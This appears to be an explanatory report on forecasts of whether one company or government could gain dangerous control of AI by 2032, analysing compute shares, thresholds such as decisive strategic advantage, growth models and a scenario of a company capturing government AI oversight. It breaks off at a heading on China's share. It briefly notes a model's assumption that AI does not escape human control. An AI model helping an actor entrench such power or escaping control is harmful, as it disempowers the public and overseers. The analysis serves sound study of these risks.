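# Forecasts of whether one company or government will gain dangerous control of AI by the early 2030s

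## What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of AI concentration estimate whether, and by when, one company or government will control so much of the world's artificial intelligence that rivals, courts, voters and other states can no longer restrain that company or government. No official body has set a threshold for this level of control, and analysts have proposed quite different ones. Some, such as a share of the world's AI chips, are roughly measurable today, but there is no agreed way to measure others, such as the ability to run a state without human help. The period at issue is the early 2030s, up to the end of 2032.

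A single actor is one company or one government that can direct the resource in question. Two rival companies are two actors. A country is not necessarily a single actor, because its companies may hold most of the world's chips while its government has no say over what runs on them. Many alarming statistics about AI concentration add together several companies, or all the companies of one country, so they don't measure how much any one actor controls.

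### Compute and the companies that hold it

Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. To compare different chips, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 chip, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Other forecasters use the electric power that the chips draw, in gigawatts (GW), which overstates the share of whoever has less efficient chips. Power figures also depend on whether they cover only the chips or the whole data centre, which draws roughly twice as much.

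Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Google and Meta are in both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies.

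The other two actors are the American and Chinese governments. A government does not control a chip merely because a company from its country bought it. Epoch AI's entry for "China", for instance, covers companies based there, not the Chinese state itself.

### Owner, user or country

Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI probably used the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, with error ranges wide enough that the order could be reversed. Each used roughly a tenth of the world's working AI compute. Google DeepMind had no clear lead in use, despite Google's lead in ownership, because about half of Google's machine-learning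 compute goes to its cloud business and part of the rest goes to recommendation systems and other products.

Epoch AI credits the five hyperscalers, all American, with 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Counted by country, the United States as a whole passed half some time ago, but its share is spread across rival companies that the government does not command, and no single actor has come near half.

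Even a count of AI chips by country is ambiguous, because a chip's owner, its user and the data centre that houses it may be under different governments. An American-owned chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents could be counted as American, Chinese or Malaysian. The right count depends on what one is worried about. The owner can refuse to renew the lease, the user gets the AI work, and the government with jurisdiction over the data centre can give it orders, tax it or seize it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, counts by region for this last sort of reason, since it treats compute as a source of geopolitical leverage as well as the means of building and deploying advanced AI.

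### Five candidate thresholds

1. A majority of world compute. Its holder could train and run more AI than all its rivals together, even if they pooled their chips.
2. A capability lead that rivals cannot close. The lead is the time between one actor reaching a level of AI ability and its nearest rival reaching it, and an actor whom nobody can catch loses the check that competition supplies.
3. Sole possession of full research automation, meaning AI that does all the work of AI research at least as well as the best human researchers. AI that improves AI might carry the first holder far ahead before anyone else could start.
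4. A large share of world output. An actor richer than most of the world combined could buy influence over institutions, or simply go around them.
5. Independence from human cooperation. Large undertakings have always needed many people who could refuse; the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a study by a careers-advice organisation, points out.

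Whether a follower can close a capability lead depends partly on what the capability is for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that where more performance is always worth having, whoever can keep multiplying its spending on compute can stay ahead. But if a task only requires a fixed level of performance, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability, a follower that keeps improving will eventually reach that level too. A lead can also do damage before anyone uses it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says foreign governments might fear for their countries' survival if one state alone had AI that outperformed people at most mental work, though it calls the underlying military capabilities speculative.

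Few authors commit to a number. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a technological or other lead large enough to allow "complete world domination", but the term describes an outcome and gives no way to measure how close anyone is to it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive if AI progress were fast enough.

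The clearest threshold is a share of world output, which Tom Davidson sets at more than 50% in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that together with robots can do both mental and physical work. With AGI, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which makes more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. If two economies follow the same accelerating path, the larger one grows faster and the gap between them widens. But a trading bloc grows like one large economy, so a leader with a quarter of world output would grow more slowly than the other three quarters if they traded with each other. A leader with more than half could stop trading altogether and still outgrow everyone else.

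Davidson calls the essay speculative and says the leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which would take a concerted national effort. One reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disputes the 50% figure, arguing that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in self-improving AI and nobody attacked or embargoed it. For scale, 80,000 Hours notes that no country today produces more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1%.

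In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) rejects using a single threshold on one metric and asks instead whether the gap between leader and follower makes itself grow. Sytsma does use one number, a 100-fold gap in income, but only to sort simulation results by severity. So the published numbers measure different things, and none has wide support. The majority-of-compute threshold has no derivation like Davidson's behind it and only marks the point at which one holder has more compute than all the others combined.

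### Why a large share is not yet the danger

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, borrows from the sociologist Max Weber to define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Concentration of power is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that dominates a market but still has to follow others' orders would not meet this definition.

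Nvidia's share of the AI chip market might count towards acquiring power, but the company has not disempowered a majority or entrenched its position. By Stead and Hobbs's figures, it took 83% of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Yet when the American government restricted exports to China, Nvidia designed separate chips, such as the H20, to fit within the rules. Its position can also be challenged, since Google and Amazon, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, have chips of their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that any argument that concentration will lead to permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

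An actor can also meet the definition without having a large share of anything. Stead and Hobbs's examples include a government that combines AI with its existing security services to repress its citizens, and someone who gains control of AI systems by hacking or force.

The five thresholds bear on different parts of this definition. Compute, a capability lead and sole possession of automated research are ways of acquiring power. So is a large share of world output, though it is closer to disempowerment if the money flows to AI's owners because other people's work has lost its value. Independence from human cooperation mainly concerns entrenchment. Stead and Hobbs list among the mechanisms of entrenchment "human redundancy", the loss of the leverage people get from their labour and from their role in armies and government, and the weakening of the generals, officials and board members on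 whom leaders have had to rely. An actor that passed one of the first three thresholds could therefore still be easy to stop, but it would be much harder to stop if it no longer needed anyone's help.

### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest method is to extend a trend. Epoch AI offers a deliberately naive case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their joint share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. About seven months later, the two companies would have more compute than exists. Extrapolation can show how soon a trend must end, but it is a poor guide to what will end it. Forecasters can also adjust the trend using their own judgement. Europe 2031 expects bottlenecks in chip-making to cut the yearly growth of world compute from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by 2031,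 and arrives at around 370 GW. The accuracy of that forecast depends on its judgement about supply chains.

A mathematical model states its causes openly. Sytsma's follows a leader and a follower through gaps in technology, in deployment (how widely each puts AI to work) and in hardware. In the simplest case, with plentiful chips and quick investment, one way for a lead to feed on itself is for this condition to hold:

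β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β is how strongly deployment improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases deployment, λx is the rate at which technology spreads to the follower, and λz is the rate at which the deployment gap closes as the market fills up. If λx is 0.15 and λz is 0.20, both inside Sytsma's ranges, the right-hand side is 0.03. The lead then grows if β and ρ are each 0.20, because their product is 0.04, but fades if they are each 0.15, because their product is 0.0225. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma lets both range from 0 to 1. The model is useful for showing which quantities decide the outcome, and that a runaway lead does not require AI that improves itself. But the share of simulated runs that end in dominance is not the probability of dominance, because it depends on the ranges Sytsma chose.

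Expert surveys record opinions, including on things no model captures, such as politics. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in the spring of 2026. Asked about 2035, 46% of respondents expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of actors. The most concentrated answer on offer was "two to three actors", so respondents could not say they expected just one. The sample came from the Council's members and a network of partner institutes, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Only 32% of that group expected concentration, against 61% of those aged 35 to 49, so a younger sample might well have produced a majority expecting concentration.

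Scenarios tell a story with dates. In the one from 80,000 Hours, an invented company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, wins three of the nine seats on a government council that takes over American AI development, and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Later it proposes a merger that would put 60% of the compute behind American AI under one owner, and the president tries to block it but fails. The story helps explain how a company could gain control. Apex gets its way mainly because officials depend on its systems, and it gains the 60% only afterwards. The scenario includes no estimate of how likely this is. Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written.

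### Conditional forecasts

Many of the best-known dates are conditional. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will take over coding and then AI research, describes its dates in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". If a law, a treaty or a voluntary pause slowed the developers, that condition would fail, and a later date would not prove the forecast wrong. To get an overall probability, a reader also needs to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how likely the event would be if one happened. For example, if a forecast gives an event a 40% chance by the end of 2032 provided no government slows AI down, a reader who thinks a slowdown is as likely as not, and that it would cut the chance to 10%, would arrive at 25% overall.

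The forecasts also depend on conditions that are easier to miss. Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force to stop one from pulling ahead. Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, works reliably and doesn't escape human control. Two forecasts with the same headline figure may therefore describe rather different scenarios.

The condition about governments affects who might gain dangerous control of AI, as well as when. A government that intervened could slow every developer equally, or it could take over the leading company, which would remove that company as a contender and bring the government closer to dangerous control itself. 80,000 Hours warns of a milder version, in which more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

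## How much of the world's AI compute one company could hold

No company held close to a majority of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned the largest share, a quarter, and shares are more even when measured by use. The following table gives Epoch AI's figures for the five developers that probably have the most compute. The last column divides each median by the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) then in operation.

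| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Share of world compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together, the five used 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, so even a company formed by merging all five would have used less than half.

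The world total is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold around 20 million H100e by then, but chips take weeks or months to install. The total in operation would be 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. Using the lower total would raise OpenAI's share from 11% to 15%, and even the top of Google DeepMind's interval would be only 21%.

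Nobody has a full breakdown of the other 62%. Epoch AI thinks it probably goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and work on AI for images, biology and robotics, among others. Recommendation systems also use a good deal, including perhaps half of Meta's chips, which help select the posts and advertisements people see. The leading developers could increase their shares by taking over some of this compute, even if nobody made more chips.

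Ownership of AI compute has slowly become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google leads because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which supply about three-quarters of its 5 million H100e. Google still had only about a quarter of the total, so no merger of two owners would have produced a majority.

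### How a power figure becomes a number of chips

Developers rarely say which chips they use, but OpenAI has disclosed the electric power of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures to H100 equivalents (H100e).

The first step is to estimate how much power reaches the computing equipment. OpenAI rounded its figure, so the true one could be up to 50 megawatts (MW) higher or lower. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the figure covers only servers and networking, and a 10% chance that it also includes cooling and other overheads. If it does include them, the power for computing would be smaller by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. After a further allowance for error, the median estimate is 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval from about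 1,440 to 2,290 MW.

The next step is to estimate how much computing that power could support. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay for installation. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but performs 2.5 times as many operations. A megawatt of H100s therefore supplies about 690 H100e, and a megawatt of GB200s about 1,210. OpenAI's likely mix supplies roughly 890 per megawatt, which gives the median of 1.74 million. If installation took longer than assumed, fewer of the new chips would have been running by December, and the estimate would be lower.

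OpenAI's cloud spending provides an independent check on the estimate based on power. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent about 1.64 million H100e at going prices. The two methods agree well for 2025. They differ more for the end of 2024, with estimates of 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, though the error ranges overlap.

The figures for the other developers rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic's 1.4 GW comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo's figures imply that Anthropic had nearly three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

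To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owns, assumes 69% of them are installed and running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. The 46% share is largely guesswork and could be anything from a third to two-thirds, which is why DeepMind's interval is the widest of the five.

Some compute could also count toward either of two companies' totals. Microsoft uses its own chips to run OpenAI's models for its customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's models. Epoch AI includes this compute in its total for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not in its total for OpenAI, which doesn't pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. But a developer may be unable to move those chips from serving customers to research, so the count that excludes them is probably a better measure of control.

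### What has changed in 2026

As of early December 2026, Epoch AI's latest table for the five developers was from December 2025, but several other figures show which way the shares are moving.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing at this rate, the world's total stock of AI compute will soon grow at about the same rate, somewhat more slowly than in 2025, when it tripled.

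The two leading independent developers are growing faster than that. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Revenue from customers increasingly funds this spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier, and reports that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

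The industry analyst Dylan Patel expects each company to end 2026 with somewhat more than 5 GW. If their chips improve at the recent rate, 5 GW would be about 6 million H100e. That would be 12% to 14% of the world total if the total grows between 2.6 and 3 times. Together the two companies would use about a quarter of the world's AI compute, up from 18% a year before.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. That is more compute than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. Google may not own all of these TPUs, however. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) notes that Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic.

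### A forecast from April 2025

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, is now old enough to check. It is separate from the Europe 2031 forecast of the same name. Dean predicted that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027, with chip performance growing by a factor of 1.35 a year and chip production by a factor of 1.65. The bottlenecks would be advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. He expected the leading company's share to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year and reach 15% to 20% of the world total, so its own compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year.

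Dean's aggregate forecasts have held up well. Dean projected 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold and 16 million were running. Dean also expected the leading company to have 9% of the world total, or about 1.6 million H100e, in the second half of 2025. OpenAI ended the year with an estimated 1.74 million, or 11%. If anything, the forecasts were too low. OpenAI's compute has grown at least fourfold a year. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have bought about 135 million H100e by the end of 2027, compared with the 100 million Dean expected.

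Dean's forecasts for individual companies were less accurate. Dean expected xAI to acquire 1.3 million H100e during 2025 and to use all its compute itself through 2027. The company, now SpaceXAI, finished 2025 with less than half that amount in total, and in 2026 it leased a whole data centre to Anthropic. Dean also expected the share of AI compute owned by Google to fall from 21% to 18% by 2027, but it was about a quarter at the end of 2025. How much compute the leader will have seems easier to predict than which company will do well, and a forecast that a particular company will gain a majority requires predicting both.

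### When two companies, or one, would pass half

In Epoch AI's naive case, with fourfold yearly growth for the leaders and threefold for the world, a leading company's share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = starting share × (4/3)^t

OpenAI and Anthropic start with about 20% of the world's AI compute between them. If that share grows by a third each year from the end of 2025, it passes 50% after about 3.2 years (ln(2.5) ÷ ln(4/3)), in early 2029.

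OpenAI alone starts from 11%, so its share would have to grow about 4.6 times to reach half of world compute. That would take 5.3 years, until around spring 2031, which is within the period at issue. Anthropic, growing at the same rate, would by then hold about a third, and everyone else would hold a sixth.

The date when OpenAI would pass half of the world's compute depends heavily on how much faster its compute grows than the world's. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year while OpenAI's still quadruples, OpenAI passes half in early 2029. If OpenAI's growth also slows, to threefold a year, the date moves to 2034. To go from 11% to half by the end of 2032, OpenAI's share would have to grow about 24% a year for seven years, which is slower than it grew over the past two years.

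So the arithmetic does not rule out a single-company majority. The trouble is Anthropic. For OpenAI to hold 50%, the two companies' joint share has to reach

50% × (1 + Anthropic's compute ÷ OpenAI's compute)

At the late-2025 ratio of about 0.68, this comes to 84%. But the ratio is rising. Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is about 0.8 times the quarterly average of $12.5 billion in OpenAI's plan for the year. At that ratio, the pair would need 90% of the world's compute before OpenAI had half. If the two companies had equal amounts, neither could have a majority, even if together they held all of the world's compute. A trend that raises both companies' shares therefore leads toward a duopoly, and one company could get a majority only by pulling away from the other or buying it.

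Everyone else would also have to accept sharing the remaining sixth, which seems unlikely. That sixth would have to cover Google DeepMind, Meta, every recommendation system and cloud customer in the world, and all of China (see the next section). Google, which owns more compute than either leader uses, would have to lease nearly all of it to competitors.

The projection also needs far more hardware than is expected to exist. If the world's compute triples every year until spring 2031, it will grow nearly 340-fold, to over 5 billion H100e. OpenAI's electrical power has been tripling each year while its compute has quadrupled, so its compute per watt has risen by about a third a year. Even if that continues, 5 billion H100e would draw about 1,300 GW. Dean put total US generating capacity in 2025 at 1,280 GW, and Europe 2031 forecasts that AI will reach only around 370 GW in 2031. Growth will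 have to slow well before OpenAI reaches half of the world's compute on this path, and each company's share will then depend on whose growth slows most.

### Patel's forecast for 2028

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, expects concentration to come sooner than Epoch AI's naive case implies. In August 2026 Patel told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that the two companies would control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028 if current trends continued. (The two Patels are not related. The interviewer appears below as Dwarkesh.)

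Patel argues that the companies that earn the most from compute can outbid others for it. Renting a megawatt of AI compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year. Almost anyone can earn that back by renting a rack of Nvidia chips and selling access to an open-weight model, but Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. Companies that earn less may do better by renting out their chips than by using them, as SpaceX found when it leased capacity to Anthropic and Google at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. The winning bidders train better models with the compute they rent, which raises their revenue per megawatt further.

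The $50 million per megawatt was probably not an average over everything Anthropic rents, at least not in the spring. Epoch AI reports annualised revenue approaching $45 billion in May. Divided by the 1.4 GW Anthropic had at the start of the year, that is $32 million per megawatt, and the true average was lower because Anthropic had more capacity by May. The $50 million is more plausible for the chips that serve customers, which Patel puts at about 40% of a developer's compute. If those chips earn $50 million per megawatt and the research chips earn nothing, the average is $20 million. That is more than the usual rent, but Patel thinks the two companies would have to pay between $25 million and $50 million per megawatt to take 70% of the compute in 2028. They could justify such prices for extra chips that serve customers, but they would need much higher revenue to pay them for all their compute.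 Patel expects their revenue to reach an average of $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, provided they can keep releasing their best models.

Patel's own numbers provide a check on the volumes. Patel expects the world to add 30 GW of AI compute in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028, with the two companies getting about 30% of the 2026 additions and 40% to 50% of the 2027 additions. Patel doesn't say how much existed at the start of 2026, but about 30 GW is a fair assumption, because the 20 million H100e sold by then would need some 22 GW at the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet, and older chips and cooling add to that. For 2028, the table uses a 60% share of additions for the two companies, on the assumption that their share keeps rising at the same pace.

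| End of | World total, GW | Two companies' share of that year's additions | Two companies' total, GW | Their share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | – | 3 | 11% |
| 2026 | 60 | 30% | 12 | 21% |
| 2027 | 110 | 45% | 35 | 32% |
| 2028 | 180 | 60% | 77 | 43% |

The two companies fall short of half of the world's AI compute, measured in watts. To reach half by the end of 2028, they would need nearly 80% of the capacity added that year. Patel also agreed with Dwarkesh that the world total would be over 200 GW by then, which implies a larger starting stock and would lower their share by about another four percentage points.

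But Patel's claim is about usable computing power, and the two companies' chips are newer than average. If each year's new chips deliver a third more computing power per watt than the last year's, the 43% becomes 48%. Patel says that current chips deliver three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation. If a generation lasts two years, that is about a doubling each year, which would raise the share to 53%. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 performs only about 1.8 times as many peak operations per watt as an H100, but peak operations may understate the gain in usable computing power. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity, the basis of H100e, grew 2.6-fold.

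However fast chips improve, the two companies' share of all compute can't exceed the largest share they have taken of any one year's additions. If they took half of what the world adds in 2028, they would hold less than half of the total. For Patel's forecast to hold, they would need to take around 60% that year. That is in line with the trend, so the forecast is plausible, but it leaves little room for a bad year.

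In the interview, Dwarkesh took the 2 GW that a leading developer had at the start of 2026 and tripled it each year, reaching 54 GW by the end of 2028. That figure is for one company, so two such companies would have 108 GW together. Patel doubted this, saying that reaching even a combined 100 GW would take 70% to 80% of the year's additions and would be "a very aggressive goal". If the additions were 70 GW, the share would be more than 90%. Patel's 70% to 80% fits better with additions of 80 GW, a figure mentioned elsewhere in the interview that Patel called an upper bound.

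Patel thinks the two companies would be slowed mostly by politics. Both were holding back their strongest models in August 2026, and a developer that can't sell its best model loses the revenue advantage that lets it outbid others. Several American states were also trying to limit new data centres, which raises prices for everyone. Chip and memory makers could also slow the two companies. If the developers can pay $50 million per megawatt, these suppliers have a strong reason to raise their prices, and the developers' money then buys less compute.

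If Patel is right, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about a quarter of the world's usable compute at the end of 2028, since they are of similar size. That share is more than twice what any developer had in 2025, and about what Google already owned then. Neither company would have a majority, and each would have a competitor about as large as itself.

### When there is no spare compute left

Up to now, the leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because others were using most of the chips. Once the leaders have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as world compute, unless they can speed up the building of chips and data centres.

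Quadrupling AI compute every year quickly becomes very expensive. Hyperscalers' spending has been growing about 70% a year, and the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has historically grown about 30% a year. From this, Epoch AI infers that world compute grows two- to threefold a year. To keep quadrupling it, Epoch AI calculates, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even after allowing for better chips. Suppose the industry spends $1 trillion in 2027, or nearly 1% of world output. Doubling that each year would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032, more than a quarter of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

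Patel's numbers for the end of the decade point to the same limit. Adding 100 GW worldwide in one year would cost about $5 trillion at current prices, and perhaps $7 trillion to $10 trillion with the power stations and buildings needed for the following years' chips. Patel's firm expects about $11 trillion of capital spending between 2024 and 2029, with some $5 trillion of it borrowed. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), using Anthropic as a test case, concludes that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle in the summer of 2026. An investment downturn would change that.

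The spending limit restricts how much compute the leaders can have, but not necessarily their share of it. If construction slowed for everyone, a company with high revenue per megawatt could still take over weaker users' contracts as they expired, so its share would rise even as its growth fell. A shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, may have the same effect, because when supply is fixed, whatever one developer buys is unavailable to others. Dean expected a wafer shortage after 2027 to reduce the yearly growth in chip production from 1.65 times to about 1.25 times.

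But OpenAI and Anthropic would also be each other's main competitors for the remaining compute. OpenAI could reach 50% of the world's compute only once the two companies together held 84% to 90%, when there would be almost no one else to outbid. After that, OpenAI could gain share only from Anthropic, which has similar revenue per megawatt and could match its offers.

### Whether landlords can withhold rented compute

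OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. A company that rented most of the world's AI compute would keep that majority only as long as the owners kept renting it out.

Google has the strongest motive to stop leasing out its chips, because it competes with the companies that rent them and could use the chips itself. If Google had ended every lease and given DeepMind all the chips it had running at the end of 2025, DeepMind would have used about 3.4 million H100e, or 21% of the world total, twice OpenAI's share. Instead, Google told investors that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2026, and it has been renting capacity from SpaceX. Google evidently thinks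 the income from leasing to Anthropic outweighs the help it gives a rival, but that could change if Google came to believe that a small lead in AI was worth more than several years of rent.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW of Amazon's computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose revenue and hurt its own investment. But it could also do more damage to Anthropic than any other compute provider could, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of the power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

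Most of this compute is leased under contracts that run for years, so an owner can't simply cut off a paying tenant. Meta's agreement with CoreWeave lasts until the end of 2031, and OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long terms. Long contracts also prevent the leading developers from outbidding rivals for chips those rivals have already leased. Owners mainly have power over new capacity and renewals, which will make up most of the world's compute in two years because the total more than doubles each year. An owner who refused to lease anything new to a tenant would soon reduce that tenant's share without breaking a contract.

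Few owners can afford to turn tenants away, however. Patel says a typical cloud company must sign up a customer before lenders will pay for the data centre, so it has no empty building to withhold. The exceptions are companies rich enough to build first and find tenants later, such as Meta and SpaceX. They can wait to see whether their own models earn more from the chips than OpenAI or Anthropic would pay. SpaceX has mostly chosen to rent its chips out. It leased Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The hyperscalers are also less able to refuse tenants than they were. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed their combined capital spending on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and a company that borrows to build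 needs tenants to cover the interest.

Withholding compute would work best if several owners did it at once. If only one refuses, the tenant can turn to the others, and both leading developers have been renting from more companies. In 2026 Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX, and OpenAI added Amazon. When asked about 100 GW for the two leaders, Patel wondered whether Google, Meta or Amazon would be willing to sell that much. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft all kept their new chips, little would be left to rent at the scale OpenAI and Anthropic need. But each of the three would know that any one of them could still rent to the excluded tenant at a very high price.

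Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to depend less on the companies that rent them computing power. Anthropic is buying TPUs and installing them with Fluidstack, a data-centre company, while OpenAI is designing its own chips. A developer that owns its chips can't lose access to them if a provider declines to renew a lease. But it then depends instead on the firms that make the chips, which for Anthropic include Google, the designer of the TPU.

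## American and Chinese compute shares and government control over developers

American companies together own a majority of the world's AI compute, though no single company does. That majority gives the US government control of AI only if it can tell those companies what to do with their chips. The Chinese government would fall far short of a majority even if it controlled every chip that Chinese companies own.

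### How Europe 2031 divides the world's compute

Europe 2031 forecasts the world's total compute, then splits it by region. It starts from the compute forecast behind AI 2027, which expected 435 GW by 2030, and lowers the figure because it expects yearly growth to slow from an earlier 3.4-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main bottleneck is the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The forecast total rises from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to 373 GW in 2031.

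The number of chipmaking machines gives a rough upper limit on AI chip production. About 700 should exist by 2031, and if they made only AI chips, the chips produced from 2026 onwards would draw 780–870 GW. Europe 2031 halves this to 390–430 GW because other kinds of chip need the same machines, and memory or packaging could run short first. The forecast requires about 343 GW of new chips, which is below the reduced limit.

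Patel's forecast is slightly higher. He expects yearly additions to rise to 90–100 GW in 2029. With another 100 GW in 2030, the total would reach about 375 GW by the end of that year. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because Europe 2031 based its count of machines on one of Patel's estimates.

The evidence for the regional shares varies in quality. The forecasters compiled a database of existing and announced AI data centres in Europe, whose capacity reaches almost 21 GW by 2031, between 5% and 6% of the world total. Outside Europe, China and the United States, they list announced projects totalling 24 GW in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea. They estimate that these other countries will have about 11% of the world total, or 41 GW, so about 17 GW would have to come from projects they don't list. China's 15% share is based on work by the AI Futures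 Project that was still unpublished. They assign the remainder, a little under 70%, to the United States.

Because the American share is a remainder, any error in the other three changes it, but only very large errors would remove the majority. If China had 30% instead of 15%, and the whole difference came out of the American share, the United States would still have more than half. Europe 2031 also describes an alternative future in which Europe builds much faster and triples its share to 15%, while the American share falls by about nine percentage points, to roughly 60%.

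The regional figures are also measured differently. The European figure covers data centres in Europe, whoever owns them, while the Chinese figure starts from chips that Chinese companies have bought. American companies will own many of the data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, so the American share would probably be above 70% if counted by ownership.

### China's share in watts and in computing power

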